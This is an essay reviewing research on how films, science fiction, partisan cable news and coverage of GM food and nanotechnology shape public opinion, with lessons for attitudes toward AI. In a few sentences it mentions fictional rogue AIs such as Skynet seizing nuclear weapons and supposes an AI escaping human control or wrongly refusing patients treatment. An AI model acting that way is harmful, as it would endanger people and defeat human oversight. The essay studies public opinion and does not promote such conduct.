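In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) studied people in Britain who had gone to see *The Day After Tomorrow*. Viewers were significantly more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks afterwards, at least in the short term. Many said they felt strongly motivated to act, though they didn't know what to do. Yet viewers also became less likely to believe that climate change would cause extreme events. *Does tomorrow ever come?* reports that they had trouble separating the science from the dramatised fiction. Apparently some became more worried about the problem in general while discounting the particular disasters they had just watched. Whether the film seemed to help climate campaigners would therefore depend on whether a survey asked about worry or about the likelihood of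 disasters.

*Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Polenz, 2004) studied cinema audiences in six German cities. Activists there had hoped the film would help their cause, while many climate scientists were sceptical and some expected a backlash. The increase in concern that Howell reports comes from the American and British studies, so audiences elsewhere may have reacted differently.

Howell's own study of *The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 film aimed at getting people to act, offers better evidence on how long a film's effects last. Viewers came out more concerned, more motivated and more confident that they could do something, but these gains had not lasted when she questioned them again 10 to 14 weeks later. People who chose to see the film were already unusually concerned, which left less room for a lasting increase but also made them the most likely to retain its message.

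### *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*

The ITV drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, shown in Britain over the first four days of January 2024, did change the political agenda. It was about people who ran local post offices and were wrongly accused of theft because the accounting software Horizon had reported shortfalls that didn't exist. Courts had convicted more than 900 of them. On 10 January, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a law to clear their names, and Parliament passed it in May. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, said she would hand back an honour after more than a million people signed a petition.

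The timing is unusually good evidence that the drama prompted the government to act quickly, even without a randomised experiment. Journalists had been reporting the scandal since 2009. The High Court had found serious faults in Horizon in 2019, the Court of Appeal had quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and a public inquiry was already under way. Few new facts emerged in the first week of January 2024, but millions of people watched the drama, and it is hard to think of another event that week that would explain the government's haste. However, this is evidence about what politicians and journalists did, and it doesn't show that voters ranked the Post Office above the cost of living or the health service.

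The drama had several advantages over *The Day After*. Its victims were real and could give interviews the next morning. The courts had already established who was right, so hardly anyone defended the convictions, whereas Shultz was ready to defend nuclear deterrence as soon as the film ended. The government could also take specific, popular action by passing a law and paying compensation. Viewers of *The Day After* had no comparable demand that both parties could accept.

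A drama about extinction from AI would have most of the disadvantages of *The Day After*. The victims would be hypothetical, experts would dispute the story, and the remedy would be unclear. A drama about people an AI system had already wronged, such as patients refused treatment, would be much closer to *Mr Bates*. It might create pressure for rules on AI without making anyone think about extinction.

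### Science fiction and attitudes to AI

The best survey evidence on AI comes from 2020 and is now dated. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) questioned a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and reinterviewed 1,205 of them that autumn. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, based on people's views on developing it, funding research on it and banning it. They also asked how often people followed technology news, watched science fiction and talked about new technology.

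The table shows the difference in support associated with one step up in each habit, such as from following technology news a few times a month to a few times a week. Brewer and colleagues controlled for traits such as party, education and income and, in the second column, also for each person's support in March.

| Habit | Support in March 2020 | Change by autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Following technology news | +0.11 | +0.10 |
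| Watching science fiction | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Talking about technology | +0.06 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Watching television of any kind | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |

The second and fourth rows come closest to testing cultivation for AI, and neither supports it. The estimate of change for science fiction is precise enough to rule out a large average effect. Going from hardly ever watching to watching nearly every day corresponds to a rise of 0.06 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to +0.2. Cultivation could still have happened before 2020. Nearly everyone had grown up with robot films, so even people who rarely watched them may have absorbed the same picture.

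An average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions, and Brewer and colleagues found signs of this. Among people who followed technology news regularly, science fiction fans were more supportive of AI than people who hardly watched it (2.89 against 2.30). But among the fans, those who often talked about technology were much less supportive than those who rarely did (1.77 against 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that the mostly favourable news made frightening films seem far-fetched, while people kept returning to those films in conversation because they were more fun to discuss. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results. The three combinations they tested added less than one percentage point to the share of variation in attitudes that the model explained, so these patterns may not appear in another sample.

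In *Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Through Entertainment Media*, Nader and colleagues (2022) used focus groups and an online survey of Americans to study how realistic people find AI in entertainment. Respondents who considered it realistic were more likely to imagine real AI as a potential emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or carries out surveillance. A single survey can't show whether films gave them these ideas or whether they already held them and so found films like *The Terminator* realistic.

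Researchers don't seem to have published comparable evidence on the AI documentaries, dramas, talk shows and podcasts of 2025 and 2026. Only audience figures are available. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, in which a rogue AI tries to seize the world's nuclear weapons, took nearly $600 million at the box office in 2025, but ticket sales don't show whether the film made viewers more worried about AI. Podcast downloads are even weaker evidence, since they don't show whether anyone listened to the part about AI. In the 2020 survey, learning about technology from documentaries or podcasts did not significantly predict support for AI. Podcasts about AI have become far more common since then, so that result may be out of date.

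### Does *The Terminator* make people afraid?

Many people blame *The Terminator*, in which a defence system called Skynet tries to wipe out humanity, for the public's fear of AI. Others complain that the film makes people laugh at a serious danger.

The 2020 survey casts doubt on the first claim. Its 1,936 respondents gave the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI, and only 35 of them (under 2%) mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. About 11% mentioned science fiction of any kind, and they were no more opposed to AI than other respondents once the researchers controlled for other traits. The 13% who mentioned AI getting out of control or causing serious harm were more opposed, by about a quarter of a point. But people who watched more science fiction were no more likely to give such an answer, and only 1% of all respondents gave one that also referred to fiction.

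A film can influence how someone imagines AI even if "robots" or "computers" is the first thing they say. An experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, which Brewer and colleagues summarise, tested the effect of such images more directly. Participants saw AI presented either as a tool of progress or as a danger, with pictures of helpful robots or of menacing characters such as Skynet. Support for AI was lowest when the menacing pictures accompanied the message about danger, and highest when the helpful robots accompanied the message about progress. Frightening images may therefore strengthen a frightening argument, at least for a few minutes, but the experiment doesn't show that decades of films have made the public afraid.

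The claim that *The Terminator* makes people dismiss the risk has even less direct evidence. The British study of *The Day After Tomorrow* makes it plausible, because viewers became less inclined to believe in extreme events after seeing an exaggerated version. They also became more concerned, which suggests that a film could have both effects people attribute to *The Terminator*. A researcher could test this by giving people the same article about losing control of AI, adding a picture of Skynet for a random half, and asking everyone how worried they were and how likely they thought a loss of control was.

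## What partisan news outlets change

Some American cable news channels have a reputation for telling people which party to support, which films and talk shows seldom do. Fox News is known for favoring the right and MSNBC the left, with CNN somewhere in between. A partisan channel can set the agenda for its part of the public by choosing which issues viewers hear about, and it can persuade them to take a side on those issues.

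The two effects overlap, because leaving out news can also persuade viewers. Those who never hear about a president's mistake will probably think better of the president.

Selective exposure makes both effects hard to measure. In a survey from 2000 and 2001, 37.5% of people who had watched Fox News in the past week called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) points out that Fox may have persuaded these viewers, or Republicans may have been more likely to choose Fox. CNN's audience showed a similar pattern, so Republicans may have watched more cable news in general. It is also hard to tell whether an outlet changes its viewers' priorities or attracts people who already share them.

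Even establishing who watches is hard. In part of the same survey, 16.6% of people recalled watching Fox News in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded a full half-hour of it in a diary.

### Fox News and the vote

DellaVigna and Kaplan used a natural experiment to avoid the problem of selective exposure. Fox News launched in October 1996, and by 2000 it was available in about a fifth of the towns with cable in the 28 states they studied. Access depended partly on when a town's cable company had reached a deal with Fox. AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, offered the channel in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%.

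Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got Fox News than in similar towns that didn't. The towns that later got the channel had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996, which is evidence against the idea that cable companies added Fox in places that were already turning Republican. Only about 35% of households could receive Fox News in 2000, so DellaVigna and Kaplan put its national effect at 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. They think this probably decided that year's very close election.

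Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races. Fox hardly covered most of these races, so the gain suggests that viewers had moved towards the party and not just towards George W. Bush. Some of the gain came from turnout, however. More people voted in towns with Fox News, particularly in Democratic districts, so the channel may have led more conservatives to vote as well as changing minds. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide mainly because the two measures of the audience differ so much.

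*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News actually had it. The effect remained after the correction, at 0.26 to 0.36 points. But comparing places with and without Fox News doesn't work for later elections, because by then almost every cable system carried the channel.

Martin and Yurukoglu therefore used channel numbers. People watch a channel more if it is at position 25 than at position 65, presumably because they reach it sooner when flicking through. Cable companies often gave new channels the next free position, so the number depended on the timing of negotiations and equipment upgrades. Fox's position didn't predict how a county had voted in 1996. Nor did it predict how much Fox News local satellite subscribers watched, which it should have done if companies had given Fox better positions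 where people liked it more. (Satellite customers had the same channel numbers nationwide.)

A typical difference in channel position (one standard deviation) added about 2.5 minutes of Fox News viewing a week. Among voters who watched more for this reason, the extra viewing raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points. For MSNBC, the estimate was close to zero but too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

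Martin and Yurukoglu also built a model in which people choose channels that suit their views, and the channels then push those views further in the same direction. In this model, removing Fox News from cable would have reduced the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because Fox gained viewers and became more conservative. The later figures are much less certain than the 0.3-point estimate, because the model extrapolates from the effect of a few minutes of viewing to a country without the channel. In the same model, cable news increases political polarisation by about as much as surveys recorded over the period, though Martin and Yurukoglu call that increase fairly small.

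Votes are an imprecise measure of how a channel affects its viewers. A Republican gain could mean that viewers changed their minds about taxes, or that they kept the same opinion but came to think taxes mattered more.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) measured priorities, knowledge and attitudes separately. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN or MSNBC, and wrote to them offering a paid survey. They then randomly divided 763 people who were willing to watch CNN for money into two groups. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 of them were paid $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox, and the other 459 got no such offer.

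The participants watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week, and 92% were Republicans. From 31 August to 25 September 2020, the group paid to watch CNN averaged 5.8 hours of it a week. To be paid, they had to pass quizzes on the programmes, and on average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

The two channels covered very different news. Taylor (2022), in *Over 700 Fox News viewers were paid to watch CNN*, reports how many words each devoted to some of the main subjects that September.

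| Subject | Fox News | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from protests and "extreme racial ideologies" | 15,003 | 1,712 |
| Severity of Covid-19 | 709 | 10,251 |
| Donald Trump's failures to protect people from Covid-19 | 2,086 | over 21,000 |

Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports or omits information depending on which party it helps. CNN did it too. It was far less likely than Fox to cover Trump's success in getting Israel to normalise relations with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

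Three days after the payments stopped, the paid group was 11 percentage points less likely than the other group to say that it was more important for the president to contain violent protesters than to deal with the coronavirus. Its members were also 5 points more likely to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and 13 points less likely to expect Black Lives Matter activists to shoot many more police if Joe Biden won. They were less inclined to believe that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against Covid at its rallies.

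Attitudes changed less. Ratings of Trump on a "feeling thermometer", which measures how warmly people feel towards someone, fell by 3 points, and the researchers found no effect on how people voted. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that views on policing, climate change and race hardly moved, though support for voting by mail rose. Participants became less likely to think Fox News would discuss it if Trump did something bad, but they didn't like CNN any more than before. So people can learn from a channel they distrust, and their priorities can change without their switching political sides.

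Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox, and the changes had almost entirely faded. That may mean that television's effects are always brief. Broockman and Kalla prefer the explanation that Fox News keeps renewing its viewers' beliefs, so their old opinions returned when they resumed watching. Since nearly everyone went back, the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, watching every evening could sustain a short-lived effect for years.

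The experiment also changed two things at once, because people who watched more CNN watched less Fox. It included only people who had agreed to watch CNN, who may have been more open to it than other Fox viewers.

### How far the channels' subjects have diverged

September 2020 was an extreme month, with a pandemic, protests and an election campaign. A University of Pennsylvania study, *Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news* (Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues, 2025), covered a much longer period. The researchers used a computer model, with people checking its work, to sort 13.4 million segments by subject from the three cable channels and the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC. They then calculated the share of each station's words devoted to each of 24 topics.

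The broadcast networks covered similar subjects throughout the ten years, while the cable channels diverged from them. Fox was the most distinctive in 2012, but by 2022 CNN and MSNBC differed from the broadcast networks about as much as Fox did. CNN and MSNBC had also become more like each other and less like Fox. Fox gave more of its coverage to immigration, terrorism, taxes and the economy, while MSNBC gave more to abortion and ethnicity.

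Broadcast news gave a larger share of its coverage than cable did to education, drugs and technology, three topics not associated with either party. Cable channels that show news all day could still have spent more total time on technology than half-hour broadcast bulletins did. Technology also includes much more than AI, and the data end in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT (Moser, 2025). Even so, technology was probably a smaller part of the news for people who watched only cable. The share of American adults who mainly watched broadcast news fell from about 35% in 2016 to 25% in 2023, while the share who mainly watched cable stayed at about 15%.

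The channels' language also diverged. Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimated how often a listener could identify a station from one or two words on a given topic, where 0.50 is chance. For cable against broadcast, the figure started at about 0.54 and rose by 0.016, while for Fox it rose by 0.025. These differences are small for a single phrase but add up quickly. In earlier research on speeches in Congress, a score of 0.54 per phrase meant a listener could name the speaker's party with 73% confidence after a minute.

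A major new event can temporarily reverse the trend. In early 2020, the stations' language became more alike as they all reported breaking news about the pandemic. It diverged again later that year, when coverage shifted to masks, lockdowns and the election.

This research describes what the stations broadcast but doesn't explain why. Shakked Noy and Aakaash Rao offer a commercial explanation in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The business of the culture war* (2025). They argue that cable channels emphasise race, crime and gender to attract people who would otherwise not watch the news. Politicians' advertisements, by contrast, mostly concern jobs, healthcare and the economy. If Noy and Rao are right, stories about AI have to compete for airtime with subjects that cable channels already know attract viewers.

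### Small audiences and indirect effects

Many political scientists have doubted that partisan news outlets matter much for public opinion. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) summarise the objection that the audience for partisan television may be too small, too partisan already, or too exposed to other sources.

Partisan television may have too few regular viewers to change national opinion much. *Love Fox?* (Lempinen, 2023) reports an estimate that about one American in seven watches more than eight hours of it a month, or roughly a quarter of an hour a day. If a channel shifted all these viewers' priorities by 11 points, as in the CNN experiment, the national figure would move by only about 1.6 points, and by less if Fox and MSNBC pushed their viewers in opposite directions.

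The claim that viewers have already made up their minds is weaker. Only 32% of Fox viewers call themselves strong Republicans, while another 42% range from less committed Republicans to independents. Broockman and Kalla argue that people form a habit of watching a channel partly for nonpolitical reasons, and so hear a slant they don't fully share. Few hear much from other sources. Among registered Republicans who watch more than eight hours of Fox News a month, only 13% also watch even one hour of broadcast news, compared with 36% of the equivalent Democrats. The participants in the CNN experiment were among the most decided voters, and they still learned new information.

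Partisan channels may also affect people who never watch them. Matthew Levendusky, whose book won the 2014 Goldsmith Book Prize (Goldsmith Awards, *2014 Winner, Goldsmith Book Prize*), accepts that the audience is small but argues that its members are unusually active in politics, which gives politicians reason to pay attention to them. Broockman told Lempinen that a Republican who appears on Fox News can expect to reach many of their own voters, which may be more useful than getting into a local paper, if one still exists. Direct evidence about politicians is harder to obtain. *A New Sheriff in Town*, a book chapter on Fox News and Congress, explains that national channels reach every representative's constituents and that representatives follow the news voraciously, so there are usually no unexposed representatives for comparison.

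The evidence for effects on other outlets is better. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) used Fox's channel position, as Martin and Yurukoglu had, to study local newspapers. In counties where the position led more people to watch Fox News, the papers' language became more like that of Republicans in Congress, apparently even in stories about local matters that Fox never covers. The most likely reason is that editors were responding to readers whose priorities had changed. It is not known whether the papers then changed anyone's vote.

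Short clips are a third route, since someone who would never watch a whole cable programme may see its angriest two minutes on a phone. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

Comparing towns with and without Fox News can miss some of the channel's indirect effects. If Fox changed a local newspaper, the comparison would include that effect. But if Fox led a senator to change position, voters in both kinds of town would hear about it, and the comparison would miss the effect. The total influence of partisan television could therefore be larger than the town studies suggest.

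### Issues with and without a party line

When an issue has no settled party position, as with AI in 2023, a partisan channel has little reason to filter the news about it, because no fact about it favors either side. These results therefore predict that coverage will be sparse and follow events, and that Fox News and MSNBC will report roughly the same facts, as they did in the first weeks of the pandemic. Regular viewers of the two channels should differ little in how important they think the issue is or what they believe about it. Individual hosts might still persuade viewers, who would have no party line to rely on, but hosts on the same channel would have no reason to all argue the same way.

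That should change once the parties take sides, because each channel would then gain from covering the parts of the subject that embarrass its opponents. Cable channels already spend much of their time on the other side. In 2024, according to CU Boulder's *'Selling anger'*, Fox covered Democrats 60% of the time, and MSNBC did the reverse. The CNN experiment suggests that the channels' audiences would diverge most in their priorities and factual beliefs, and much less in their feelings about the parties. Among regular viewers, the differences on particular questions might reach 5 or 10 points and last as long as they kept watching, but across the whole public they would be far smaller.

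This forecast extrapolates from elections, protests and a pandemic, and AI may not divide the parties as neatly. If each party included both AI enthusiasts and people who feared AI, a channel that took a side would annoy some of its own audience, so it might choose to cover other subjects instead.

Even a clear partisan gap in opinion would not prove that the channels caused it, because politicians' messages also reach people who never watch cable news. If the gap between Republicans and Democrats were just as wide among people who watched neither Fox nor MSNBC as among viewers, watching the channels could not be the main cause. A wider gap among viewers would be harder to interpret, because people with stronger partisan views may be more likely to choose these channels.

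## Genetically modified food and the effect of sheer volume of coverage

When political parties have no settled position on a technology, news outlets give people few cues about which side to take. The American sociologist Allan Mazur argued in the early 1980s that heavy coverage turns people against a disputed technology even if the reporting is balanced. Genetically modified (GM) food, made from crops or microbes whose genes scientists have altered, is a good test of this claim because Britain had a sudden burst of coverage in 1999 and the United States never had a comparable one.

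### Mazur's argument and its rivals

Mazur noticed that opposition to a technology tended to rise at the same time as coverage of it. As Gutteling, in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, quotes him, this suggested that "media attention tends to elicit a conservative public bias". "Conservative" here means preferring to do without something new, whatever one's party. The argument behind this quantity-of-coverage hypothesis runs roughly as follows:

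1. When journalists cover a dispute about a technology heavily, it reaches many people who had never thought about the subject.
2. Most of them don't follow the technical arguments, but they do notice that experts disagree about whether the technology is safe.
3. People who are unsure whether something is safe would rather do without it.
4. Opposition therefore rises with coverage, even if every story gives both sides equal space, and falls again when coverage does.

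The last step also assumes that people forget their doubts once the stories stop. Mazur's evidence was indirect. Gutteling notes that Mazur judged the public's reaction by measures such as the size of demonstrations in a given year. Demonstrations make news, so a year of large protests would also be a year of heavy coverage, even if the coverage had changed nobody's mind.

The rival view is that opinion depends on the tone and framing of coverage rather than its volume. *Mass media framing of biotechnology* (2007) found that news about farm biotechnology was more negative than news about medical biotechnology, across different years and places, and suggests that this could be why people came to think better of the medical uses. On this view, a large increase in neutral stories should have little effect on opposition, whereas Mazur would expect opposition to grow. Real coverage rarely shows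 which view is right, because newspapers often become more hostile to a technology just as they start writing about it more.

A broader account from the late 1980s, the social amplification of risk, allows for both. Information about a hazard passes through scientists, officials, campaigners and journalists before it reaches the public, and any of them can make the hazard seem larger or smaller. For example, an editor can put it on the front page, or a regulator can treat it as routine. The public's reaction then has consequences, such as lost sales or new laws, which make further news.

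People seem to worry about saturated fat less than the risk warrants. In *Public perception of a range of potential food risks*, Kirk, Greenwood and colleagues (2002) asked British people about five food hazards. Respondents dreaded saturated fat much less than GM food, salmonella or BSE ("mad cow disease"), even though official policy was to get people to eat less saturated fat.

HSE (2001), a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, concludes that the framework is useful for raising questions but doesn't fully explain how varied media affect their audiences, partly because journalists also respond to what the public already cares about. The framework can also explain either public alarm or its absence, by assuming that someone amplified the risk or played it down. Mazur's hypothesis is easier to test because evidence could show it to be wrong.

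### The British storm of 1999

*The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for Parliament, followed eleven British newspapers and four BBC programmes through the first half of 1999. The study also describes the period from 1973 to 1996, when biotechnology received fairly heavy, mostly positive coverage in Britain and public support was fairly high. Shoppers mostly accepted cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast, and later GM tomato paste.

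In March 1996, the health minister announced that a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, had probably come from eating beef infected with BSE. Many people took this as proof that they couldn't rely on the government to keep food safe. That autumn, shipments of North American soya and maize began to arrive with GM and ordinary crops mixed together, which made it hard for food companies to label their products accurately.

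Opposition then grew over two years. In April 1998 the frozen food retailer Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-label products, and in June the Prince of Wales called for a public debate. In August, the scientist Arpad Pusztai said in a television documentary that GM potatoes had damaged rats' immune systems. His institute suspended him for announcing unpublished results that other scientists hadn't reviewed.

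The *Daily Mail* launched a campaign against GM food on 6 February 1999, and the *Independent on Sunday* followed a day later. On 12 February, the *Guardian* published a letter from about twenty scientists supporting Pusztai. GM food then led the national news for eight to ten days. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the house of the prime minister, Tony Blair. The leader of the opposition demanded a moratorium, which Blair refused.

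Durant and Lindsey found that the divide was between papers that campaigned and papers that didn't. Many people blamed the tabloids and their "Frankenstein food" headlines, but the campaigners included broadsheets such as the *Guardian*. On the day the *Mirror* called Blair "The Prime Monster" for eating GM food, the *Daily Telegraph* ran "Blair gives his blessing to GM foods". Comparing how opinion changed among readers of those two papers would have been a useful test of Mazur's claim, since both groups saw a lot of coverage but in very different tones.

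Political journalists wrote about a third of the news stories, and science and technology correspondents wrote only a tenth. In January, a quarter of articles about GM food also mentioned BSE or something related to it, though that share fell as coverage turned to villains and details specific to GM food. Durant and Lindsey conclude that public opinion moved from cautious approval in 1996 to sceptical disapproval in late 1999.

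### What went back to normal and what didn't

Researchers seldom have data from before a food scare, because nobody knows when one is coming. But Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The media and genetically modified foods*, measured British attitudes before, during and after the burst of reporting in spring 1999. People saw more risk in GM food as reporting increased and less as it eased off. They also came to see fewer benefits, and this did not recover. Their trust in the institutions that regulate food didn't change.

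Mazur's argument predicts the rise and fall in perceived risk, but not the lasting loss of perceived benefits, because it concerns doubts about safety. The loss may have lasted because shops were withdrawing GM products at the time, so people had little chance to discover any benefits. Frewer and colleagues describe the loss as apparently permanent, but they published in 2002, so they can't have followed it for much more than three years. The result for trust is also less reassuring than it seems, because there may not have been much trust left to lose. In a poll early that February, most people already said they didn't trust ministers to make the right decisions on food safety.

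Kirk and colleagues also surveyed 1,182 people in autumn 1998, a third of them again in each of February, April and July 1999, and approached everyone again that autumn. Their measure of dread combined items such as worry and the likelihood and seriousness of harm. Between the two autumns, dread of salmonella changed by 0.09 standard deviations, the most of any of the five hazards, so dread of GM food changed by less. Only 33% of the people first invited took part, and the researchers pooled the three middle rounds, which would obscure a peak in February. Still, the result is consistent with a fear that rose and faded within the year.

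It fits less well with the idea that the storm of coverage turned the British against GM food. If people dreaded GM food no more in late 1999 than in late 1998, the shift from approval to disapproval either was well under way before the storm or had more to do with benefits than with fear. Probably both are true. The supermarket Iceland dropped GM ingredients ten months before the *Guardian* printed the letter, presumably because it thought customers would approve, and the *Daily Mail* may have guessed the same about its readers. Durant and Lindsey argue that coverage escalates when it matches concerns people already have.

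### Why American coverage stayed low and technical

American opinion was calmer than European opinion. In a 1999 *Science* article, George Gaskell and colleagues compared the amount of coverage, its tone, public knowledge and trust in regulators in Europe and the United States. Europeans clearly trusted their regulators less. But because the two places differed in several ways at once, the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. It also helps to know why Americans read so little about the subject.

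Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, analysed all 767 relevant articles they could find in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* up to 2004. In most years of the 1990s, the two newspapers together published fewer than twenty. Even in 2000, the busiest year, GM crops received only moderate coverage.

| Topic | Articles in the two papers in 2000 |
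|---|---|
| Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute | 774 |
| Safety of Firestone tyres | 463 |
| Human Genome Project | 324 |
| Climate change | 234 |
| Plant biotechnology | 155 |
| Mad cow disease | 91 |
| Nanotechnology | 33 |

Nisbet and Huge trace this to 1986, when the Reagan administration decided that existing agencies would regulate GM products under existing law. Officials considered short-term risks to health and the environment but not social and ethical objections. Most decisions were then made inside agencies, where scientists and companies took part and there was little of the open conflict that political reporters look for. From 2000 to 2002, business reporters wrote 32% of the articles, and political and general reporters wrote 12%.

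The articles were correspondingly dry. Nisbet and Huge scored how prominent each theme was in each article as 0, 1 or 2. Regulatory details averaged at least 1 in four of the six periods studied, while ethics never averaged more than 0.38. By contrast, the same newspapers covered stem cell research as a moral and political fight, and ran nearly 500 articles on it in 2001. Dramatic framing seems to help increase the amount of coverage, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate.

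The best opportunity for an American controversy over GM food came in September 2000, when a coalition of campaign groups had taco shells tested and found StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed because of worries about allergies. Kraft recalled its shells and other companies followed, taking millions of boxes off the shelves. Yet polls showed that public concern remained minimal. The story competed with a presidential election and then with the disputed count in Florida.

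In the StarLink case, an unapproved product got into food, while the British controversy grew out of unpublished research on rats. If events moved opinion regardless of how much coverage they got, Americans should have been more alarmed than the British. That they weren't supports Mazur but doesn't settle the question, because editors may have given StarLink modest space when they saw that readers weren't very interested.

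### How well the hypothesis holds up

The strongest support for Mazur is that perceived risk in Britain rose and fell with coverage. The calm in America also fits. But biotechnology remained popular in Britain through decades of fairly heavy coverage before 1996. The Human Genome Project got twice as many articles as GM crops in 2000, yet according to Nisbet and Huge, the public was enthusiastic about it.

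Mazur could fairly reply that his claim applies only to technologies in dispute. But the claim would then depend on framing as well as volume, because journalists are already framing a technology when they present it as a dispute about safety. A narrower version of the hypothesis is plausible, which is that once coverage is about danger, more of it makes people see more risk, at least for a while. The British case can't show that balanced coverage would have had the same effect, since several of the largest papers were openly campaigning.

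The hypothesis also doesn't explain why opposition lasted. According to *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide*, the share of Europeans reluctant about GM food fell from 86% in 1999 to 66% in 2010 and 60% in 2019. Most people were still reluctant twenty years after the headlines, so something besides current coverage must be sustaining the reluctance.

Distrust after BSE is one possible explanation. According to Just Food, the researchers Lynch and Vogel argue that BSE opened a "political window" for opponents of new food technology that had no parallel in the United States. In its review of earlier studies, *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?* notes that people who trust public authorities, scientists and manufacturers tend to accept GM food more readily, while people who trust environmental groups tend to accept it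 less. Distrust would help explain why the British were so ready to believe Pusztai, but it is less obvious why it should still matter so much in 2019.

Campaign groups clearly supplied journalists with stories, but campaigning alone is not enough to alarm the public. American groups also campaigned, and StarLink was about as useful a discovery as they could hope for. Their campaigns cost the industry a lot of money but did not frighten the public.

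The availability of GM food in shops may have mattered more. Once European manufacturers and supermarkets withdrew GM ingredients, their customers had no chance to get used to them. Americans went on eating them, mostly without knowing. According to Lynch and Vogel, about 60% of the food in American shops came from biotechnology products by the end of 1999. *How French culture influences the framing of genetic modifications on the internet* cites the lack of compulsory labels as a significant reason why American consumers are more accepting, though some of that apparent acceptance is a lack of awareness.

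The explanation that accounts for most of the evidence is that most buyers saw little benefit in the products. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* points out that the first GM foods in Europe mainly helped producers. Consumers reasonably asked why they should eat them. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, argue that Europeans rejected GM food more because they saw no benefit than because they thought it dangerous. If so, even a small doubt about safety was reason enough to refuse it. This would also explain why Europeans accept medical biotechnology, and why opposition outlasted the fear that Frewer and colleagues recorded. The weakness of this explanation is that people may deny a technology's benefits because they already dislike it.

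More recent surveys have found similar results. In Norway, 68% of consumers were positive about gene editing in farming when its purpose was to reduce pesticide use and prevent crop losses. However, people can evidently be familiar with the subject after decades of news and still know very little about it. *Public perception and acceptance of biotechnology in agriculture*, a study of Poland, reports that many people who recognise terms such as "GMO" can't define them correctly.

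### What AI has in common with GM food

People have expected other technologies, such as nanotechnology, to repeat the history of GM food, and AI resembles GM food in some ways. Experts disagree in public about whether AI is safe, and few people can judge the arguments. Consumers told Kirk and colleagues that they could only occasionally tell whether food contained the hazards in question, and it is often just as hard to tell whether an AI system produced a picture or a customer service message. A burst of frightening coverage could therefore raise the perceived risk of AI, much as it did for GM food in Britain, and it might fall again a few months later.

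The big difference between AI and GM food is that people use AI and many find it helpful. Someone who relies on a chatbot for work has a reason to tolerate some doubt about its safety. Shoppers had no such reason to accept GM soya, which companies had altered to help growers. Daily use also reminds people of AI's benefits, so bad publicity is less likely to have a lasting effect on how useful they think it is. Annenberg found heavy users much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country, though people who already liked AI may have been quicker to start using it.

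AI is also harder to refuse than GM food. Shoppers could buy a different product, and a few supermarkets could keep GM ingredients from nearly everyone by not stocking them. Nobody has similar control over access to AI, which companies sell directly to the public and employers build into ordinary software.

These differences protect today's AI products from public opposition better than they protect the development of more powerful ones. A person can like a chatbot that drafts letters and see no personal benefit in a system that might escape human control. They would then have the same reason to oppose that system as people had to oppose GM food, which is that it carries an uncertain risk and offers them nothing in return. Data centres may be the closest match to GM food, because the people who live beside one get the noise and perhaps a higher electricity bill, while most of the benefits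 go to users and companies elsewhere.

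## Nanotechnology and opinion formed with little knowledge

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, where substances can behave differently than they do at larger scales. The public stayed calm about it in the early 2000s, although many observers feared a backlash like the one against GM food. A prominent technologist had warned that nanotechnology could end in disaster, a bestselling novelist had written a thriller about the danger, and few people knew enough to judge either. The public's calm seems to suggest that alarming media have little power over opinion.

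### Grey goo and the expected backlash

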